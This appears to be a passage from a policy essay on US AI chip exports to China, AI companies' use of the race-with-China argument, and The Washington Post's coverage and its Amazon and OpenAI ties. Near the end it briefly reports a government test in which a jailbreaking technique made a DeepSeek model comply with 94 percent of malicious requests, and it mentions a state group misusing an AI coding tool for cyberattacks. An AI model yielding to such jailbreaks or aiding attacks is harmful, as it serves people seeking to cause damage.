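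Over a longer period, supporters of selling the chips have a better case. Huang told Congress in December 2026 that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, according to an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026). Guaranteed customers are a good reason to build more factories, but the Chinese government was already paying for factories when American chips were easy to buy. It made self-sufficiency in chips a national security priority after the United States acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019, and had put more than $100 billion into the effort by 2023. The historian Chris Miller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that renewed access to American chips was unlikely to slow that effort.

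Beijing's reluctance to let firms buy the chips weakens the supporters' case, because Chinese developers can't become dependent on chips that their government keeps out. It is also some evidence that the supporters are right about Huawei, since the government would have less reason to hold American chips in Hong Kong if they did no harm to Chinese chipmakers. Beijing may have had other reasons. Chinese regulators said they feared hidden code in the H20, which Nvidia denies was there, and the Atlantic Council raised the possibility that Beijing had refused the H20 to get something better. But Beijing also restricted the better chip it was later offered, which is easier to explain as protection of domestic chipmakers than as bargaining.

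### Does China need the chips, and would its military benefit?

Opponents of the sales say China's biggest shortage is computing power. The head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, said in 2024 that access to chips was the company's biggest obstacle. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Chinese chips in the summer of 2025 and failed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that H200 sales would cut America's lead over China in AI computing power in 2026 from about tenfold to fivefold.

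That estimate assumed that China would take the chips. Chinese companies did want them, and Reuters describes growing demand for computing power in China even as the government restricted imports. The government has accepted the resulting shortage in order to become independent of American suppliers, but people in China disagree about whether it should. *Acceleration or Autonomy*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, describes arguments by Chinese state media and policy commentators for buying H200s to speed up AI development now, and for refusing them to protect the country's autonomy later. Opponents of the US decision to sell were right about how valuable the chips were to Chinese developers, but the decision has so far had less effect than they feared, largely because Beijing imposed its own restrictions.

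The military argument is harder to test. Twenty former officials wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in July 2025 that even the H20 would support autonomous weapons and surveillance. FDD (2025), a think tank that takes a hard line on China, argues that parts from Nvidia, Intel and other American firms have already helped China's military AI programme grow. The Post's two missile investigations make this plausible, although neither was about Nvidia's AI chips. Supporters of the sales reply that the Chinese government doesn't trust American chips enough to use them in its military.

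The military argument against licensed sales depends largely on how many chips China's military needs. If a few thousand are enough, smugglers could supply them even if Washington stopped those sales. If the military depends instead on the general strength of Chinese AI companies, the military argument is the same as the argument about computing power.

The two sides also focus on different time frames. Any gain from keeping Huawei small would take years to appear, while a Chinese developer can use a new chip as soon as it arrives. In *If superintelligence isn't imminent the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, Brookings argues that the right policy depends on how fast AI advances. If AI is accelerating towards systems far more capable than people, a temporary lead in computing power could be decisive and tight controls make sense, but market share matters more if progress levels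 off.

### The Post's editorials and Miller's article

The Post's opinion section opposed both revenue-sharing deals. Its editorial of 11 August 2025, reprinted in the Associated Press's *Editorial Roundup* on infonews.ca, called the H20 deal good for Nvidia's shareholders and bad for America. Most of the editorial was about the relationship between government and business. The Post described the deal as "inappropriate state intervention in the U.S. economy" and compared it with the government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel and Apple's promise to invest $100 billion in American manufacturing. It warned that a future Democratic president could use the same methods. The Post devoted one paragraph to national security, arguing that a few billion dollars in revenue does nothing to reduce the risk of transferring advanced technology.

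In December, The Washington Post (2025) gave security much more space. Its editorial on the H200 contrasted the chip sales with Trump's tariffs, which the administration had justified on national security grounds, and said there was "indisputably a stronger case" for blocking advanced chips than for taxing Canadian car parts. It cited the Institute for Progress estimate and a recent case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used an AI coding tool from the American company Anthropic for cyberattacks. It also repeated the constitutional objection to an export tax. But it conceded that Biden's controls might have been bad policy, and said only that the hawks "may not be wrong" in comparing old chips to old fighter jets.

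The Post kept the same editorial line from August to December but shifted its emphasis. In August it mainly objected to a president making private bargains with companies, and in December to a president selling China something dangerous while taxing harmless imports. Both positions were consistent with Jeff Bezos's instruction that the opinion section defend free markets, because the Post treated advanced chips as one of the exceptions that even committed free traders accept.

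In *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*, published on 10 December and labelled as opinion, Miller (2025) argued that the sales threatened the American AI industry as well as national security. Controls on chipmaking machines hurt the companies that sell them but help American chipmakers by slowing their Chinese competitors. Similarly, controls on chips hurt Nvidia but help American cloud companies, which rent out computing power and would otherwise compete with Chinese companies using the same chips. Cloud companies often earn margins above 25 percent on AI services, so the government's fee could be small compared with what the rest of the industry stood to lose.

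Miller used this to explain a change in Congress. Lawmakers had nearly passed the Gain AI Act, which in Miller's account would have required 30 days' notice before the Commerce Department approved a sale of high-end AI chips to China, and would have let Congress block the sale. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, although big technology companies had rarely backed export controls before. The White House successfully lobbied against it. Congress was considering new controls again in the autumn of 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

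Miller's article disclosed that Bezos founded Amazon and owns the Post. The December editorial did not mention Amazon or include this disclosure, though it opposed chip sales that Amazon also had a commercial reason to oppose. That is not evidence that Bezos influenced the editorial, and it does not affect whether the security argument is sound. Miller's article was still more useful than the editorial for working out who gains from the controls, because it named the companies on each side.

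## How did AI companies use the race with China, and how did the Post treat the argument?

The Post has also published opinion articles by people whose companies stood to gain from the policies they proposed. On 25 July 2024 it ran "Who will control the future of AI?" by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman argued that the United States had to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI and set out what Washington should do to achieve this.

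### Altman's article

*Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) summarised Altman's article for Fortune. Altman described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and open up access to it. In the other, authoritarian governments use it to entrench and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He warned that if such governments took the lead, they would force companies to share user data and would build new cyberweapons.

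Altman made four requests, which he also discussed with Axios the day before the article came out:

- **Security:** Altman wanted government and industry to develop defences against hackers who might steal training data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI would get help protecting its most valuable property.
- **Infrastructure:** He wanted far more data centres and power plants. OpenAI needs both, and public support would make them cheaper or quicker to build.
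- **Commercial diplomacy:** He asked for clear rules on export controls, foreign investment and the chips and data that data centres abroad may hold. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* points out that the friendly countries to which he wants to export American AI are also OpenAI's potential customers.
- **Shared norms:** He suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or ICANN, which manages internet domain names. OpenAI's gain is less obvious here. Inspectors like the IAEA's could constrain the company, but a coordinating body like ICANN probably wouldn't do so very much.

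A request can benefit OpenAI and still be good policy. But the IAEA proposal is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no third option, because an agreement among rivals to limit what they build would be one. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the IAEA, and an AI agency could not inspect Chinese developers unless China joined.

In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consulting firm Eurasia Group said Altman wanted to make the AI industry a "national champion" that the government would subsidise. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell noted that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies, but not about AI companies taking it from the people who created it.

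Altman had made a similar argument privately to US intelligence officials in 2017. According to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from May 2026, he asked for billions of dollars in public funding for OpenAI, on the grounds that the Chinese already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

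### Is the lead narrow, and does it matter?

The race argument has three premises: that America's lead is narrow, that it matters greatly who leads, and that the proposed policy would protect the lead.

There is fairly good evidence that the American lead in AI models is narrow. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's cheaply trained model had shaken the stock market, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In May 2026, a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). These are different kinds of estimate, but together they give little sign that the gap closed between those dates. If AI is improving faster now than in 2025, an eight-month gap also means a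 bigger difference in ability.

America's lead in chips is much wider than its lead in models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic attributes the small gap in models to China's talented researchers, to smuggled and rented chips, and to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model.

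Critics also doubt that China is running the same race. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI across the economy. Nor has the government gathered the country's computing power for one big project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and they could threaten an American lead without a state plan. (Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic.)

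The value of a lead in AI depends on what a country can do with it. Amodei argues that AI systems will help build better AI systems, so a country might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Anthropic adds that powerful AI could let a government surveil and repress people without the many enforcers it now needs. Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. Countries that adopted those technologies late still benefited from them, and if AI spreads in the same way, an eight-month lead is worth much less.

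Recent AI progress supports Amodei on at least one point, since a lead of even a few months can matter in cybersecurity, though this doesn't show that a lead would become permanent. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A hostile government with such a model could find the same kinds of bugs and exploit them before anyone fixed them.

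### Would the policies protect the lead?

Companies can attach the race argument to almost any request, so it needs separate evidence each time. In OpenAI's March 2025 proposals to the White House, for example, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, asked for lighter regulation, more infrastructure, faster government adoption of AI and freedom to train on copyrighted works. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every proposal.

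On copyright, Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use whatever data they liked, and that "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies could not rely on fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. More data does help developers, but Lehane did not estimate how much worse American models would be if companies had to pay for some of it. In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's legal position defensible but objected to the suggestion that authoritarians would otherwise win.

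Lehane also argued that state AI laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the laws burden American developers enough to change which country leads. Critics in both parties reject the conclusion. In an essay that Axios (2025) reported on, Democratic senator Chris Murphy agreed that America should want to lead but thought it probably wouldn't if the industry got its way. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that Americans will not adopt AI they don't trust, and that Congress should set federal standards before it overrides state laws.

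OpenAI has better evidence on electricity. In a second submission in October, Lehane (2025) wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. A shortage of power for data centres would hold American developers back even if China had no AI industry. But China's abundant power has not made up for its shortage of chips, so the difference in generating capacity is a poor measure of who is ahead.

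The most serious objection is that racing makes AI less safe. Anthropic accepts much of this. It warns that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It proposes a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it says would give democracies time to set rules. It also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It cites a US government test in which a common jailbreaking technique got a DeepSeek model to comply with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

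A lead over China would not stop American companies from racing each other, though, and Anthropic's own favourable scenario for 2028 has several of them at the frontier. They would use the extra time for safety only if they agreed to or the government made them. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Transformer's author on a paper about the race narrative, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. If each government believes the other is racing, both have a reason to speed up and little reason to negotiate. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai that month said this had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures.

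Anthropic replies that a large American lead would improve the prospects for talks with China. It might, if Beijing negotiated from weakness, but a government that fears permanent inferiority could also spend and cheat more.

### OpenAI and Anthropic asked for different policies

Concern about China appeared in nearly every submission for the Action Plan, according to Just Security. But Meyer (2025) showed in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the companies wanted different things. The table compares OpenAI's two 2025 submissions with Anthropic's March 2025 submission and its 2026 paper.

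| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Keep strict controls and perhaps extend them | Ban the H20 as well; stop smuggling and the use of data centres abroad |
| Chips for other countries | Let more countries import without a cap | Tighten the caps on countries outside the top tier |
| Electricity | 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, tax credits, faster permits | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027, faster permits |
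| Rules for developers | Voluntary federal testing in return for relief from state laws | A strong government role in security testing |

The two companies disagreed most about third countries. Lehane wanted as much of the world as possible to build on American technology before Chinese companies offered an alternative. Anthropic thought chips sold to those countries might end up serving China. Nvidia extended Lehane's argument to China itself. Since companies used the race with China to argue both for selling more chips and for selling fewer, the race alone can't settle which policy is right.

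Anthropic's position also suits its business. Tighter controls would hold back Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would protect the models it sells. The Next Web similarly argues that OpenAI benefits if the world wants American models, and that Anthropic benefits if being cautious and hard to copy is a commercial advantage.

Amodei underestimated smuggling. In January 2025 he thought a million chips might be physically hard to smuggle, but Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about two-thirds of a million into China by the end of that year, and its range extends well beyond a million. The estimate strengthens Anthropic's case for better enforcement but weakens Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's stock of chips showed the controls were working.

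### How the Post reported the lobbying

About a week before Altman's article, the Post reported in *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024; copy on the trade site ITPro Today) that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate, had drafted an executive order on AI. The draft, which the Post obtained exclusively, called for a series of large military AI projects, an immediate review of "burdensome" regulations, and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate models and protect them from foreign adversaries. An anonymous source told the paper that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute said the draft was not its official position.

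The reporters wrote that more military spending on AI would probably help Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI, which already had Pentagon contracts and whose executives had supported Trump. They attributed the argument about competing with China to Trump, who said Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him AI needed more energy. They did not examine whether the United States was in a race with China or whether China's progress justified the programme.

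Six months later, the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page advertisement in the Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Ten days after that, the Post published an opinion column by Fareed Zakaria headlined "DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that set off the space race. The policy analyst Thierer cited the column in testimony to Congress. Both the advertisement and the column brought the race framing to the Post's readers, but neither came from its reporters.

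In November 2025 the Post obtained another draft order, which directed the Justice Department to sue states that pass AI laws. According to GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Drafting Executive Order to Limit State AI Laws* (2025), the Post confirmed the document with a person familiar with the White House effort and warned that the plan might exceed the president's powers. The warning was well founded. When OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in March, Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that overriding them would take an act of Congress.

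In December David Sacks defended the White House policy of overriding state rules by arguing that they would let China "race ahead". The same week, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. The BusinessWorld column *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025) concluded that the administration treated China as a "useful bogeyman" until American companies wanted to sell to it. The two decisions are compatible if, as Sacks thought, winning means getting the world to use American technology. But his slogan doesn't fully explain how the race can justify overriding state legislatures and also permit selling strong chips to the opponent.

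In these two reports, the Post's newsroom did not adopt the race framing. It questioned the interests and legal powers behind the policies more than it tested the framing against evidence about China. Two reports are too few to characterise all of the Post's coverage. Both were also scoops about leaked documents, and reporters on such stories usually concentrate on what a document would do and who is behind it.

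The argument has since spread well beyond such documents. Fortune (2026) reported that China came up in nearly every session of a March conference of technology executives and lawmakers. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* describes a theory that Chinese propaganda is partly behind local opposition to data centres. Experts told Semafor it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the opposition.

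### The Post's ties to Amazon and OpenAI

Jeff Bezos's company Amazon rents out computing power, designs AI chips called Trainium and has invested in Anthropic. Faster permits for data centres and power lines would clearly help Amazon, but its interest in export controls is harder to work out. Amazon supported the Gain AI Act, but Transformer notes that a trade group representing it has opposed stronger controls. Comparing the Post's position on chips with Amazon's interest therefore isn't enough to show whether Bezos influenced that position.

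The Post also has a direct agreement with OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Since April 2025, ChatGPT has shown summaries and quotations from the Post's articles, with links to them. Digiday points out that the announcement is about showing articles to users, while OpenAI's earlier deals with Axel Springer and Time explicitly covered training. The journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis has called AI companies' payments to publishers "pure lobbying", according to The Decoder. Altman's article came out nine months before the agreement, and the timing gives no reason to think that one led to the other.

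The Post's reporters have a better record of disclosing such ties than its editorial writers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Did The Washington Post pull its punches on Amazon and USPS?* (2018) found that the paper was usually quick to disclose its connection to Amazon. Folkenflik (2025) reported for NPR in *'Washington Post' editorials omit a key disclosure* that the Post's reporters still did so routinely, but that three editorials within two weeks had left out Bezos's interests. The editorials supported Trump's White House ballroom, to which Amazon had donated; small nuclear reactors, in which Amazon had invested; and self-driving cars in Washington, where an Amazon company planned to operate. The Post added a disclosure to the ballroom editorial after a journalism professor asked about the omission, but didn't tell readers it had made the change.

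All three editorials took positions that suited Bezos financially, and he had intervened in the opinion section before, blocking its endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024 and setting its new direction the following year. These are good reasons to expect disclosure when the Post's editorials discuss AI, but they are not evidence that he dictated any of the three. There is also no direct evidence that Amazon's interests or the OpenAI agreement changed the paper's news coverage of the race with China. The July 2024 report named the companies likely to profit, which is modest evidence against a general bias towards the AI industry, but Amazon was not among them and the OpenAI agreement did not yet exist.
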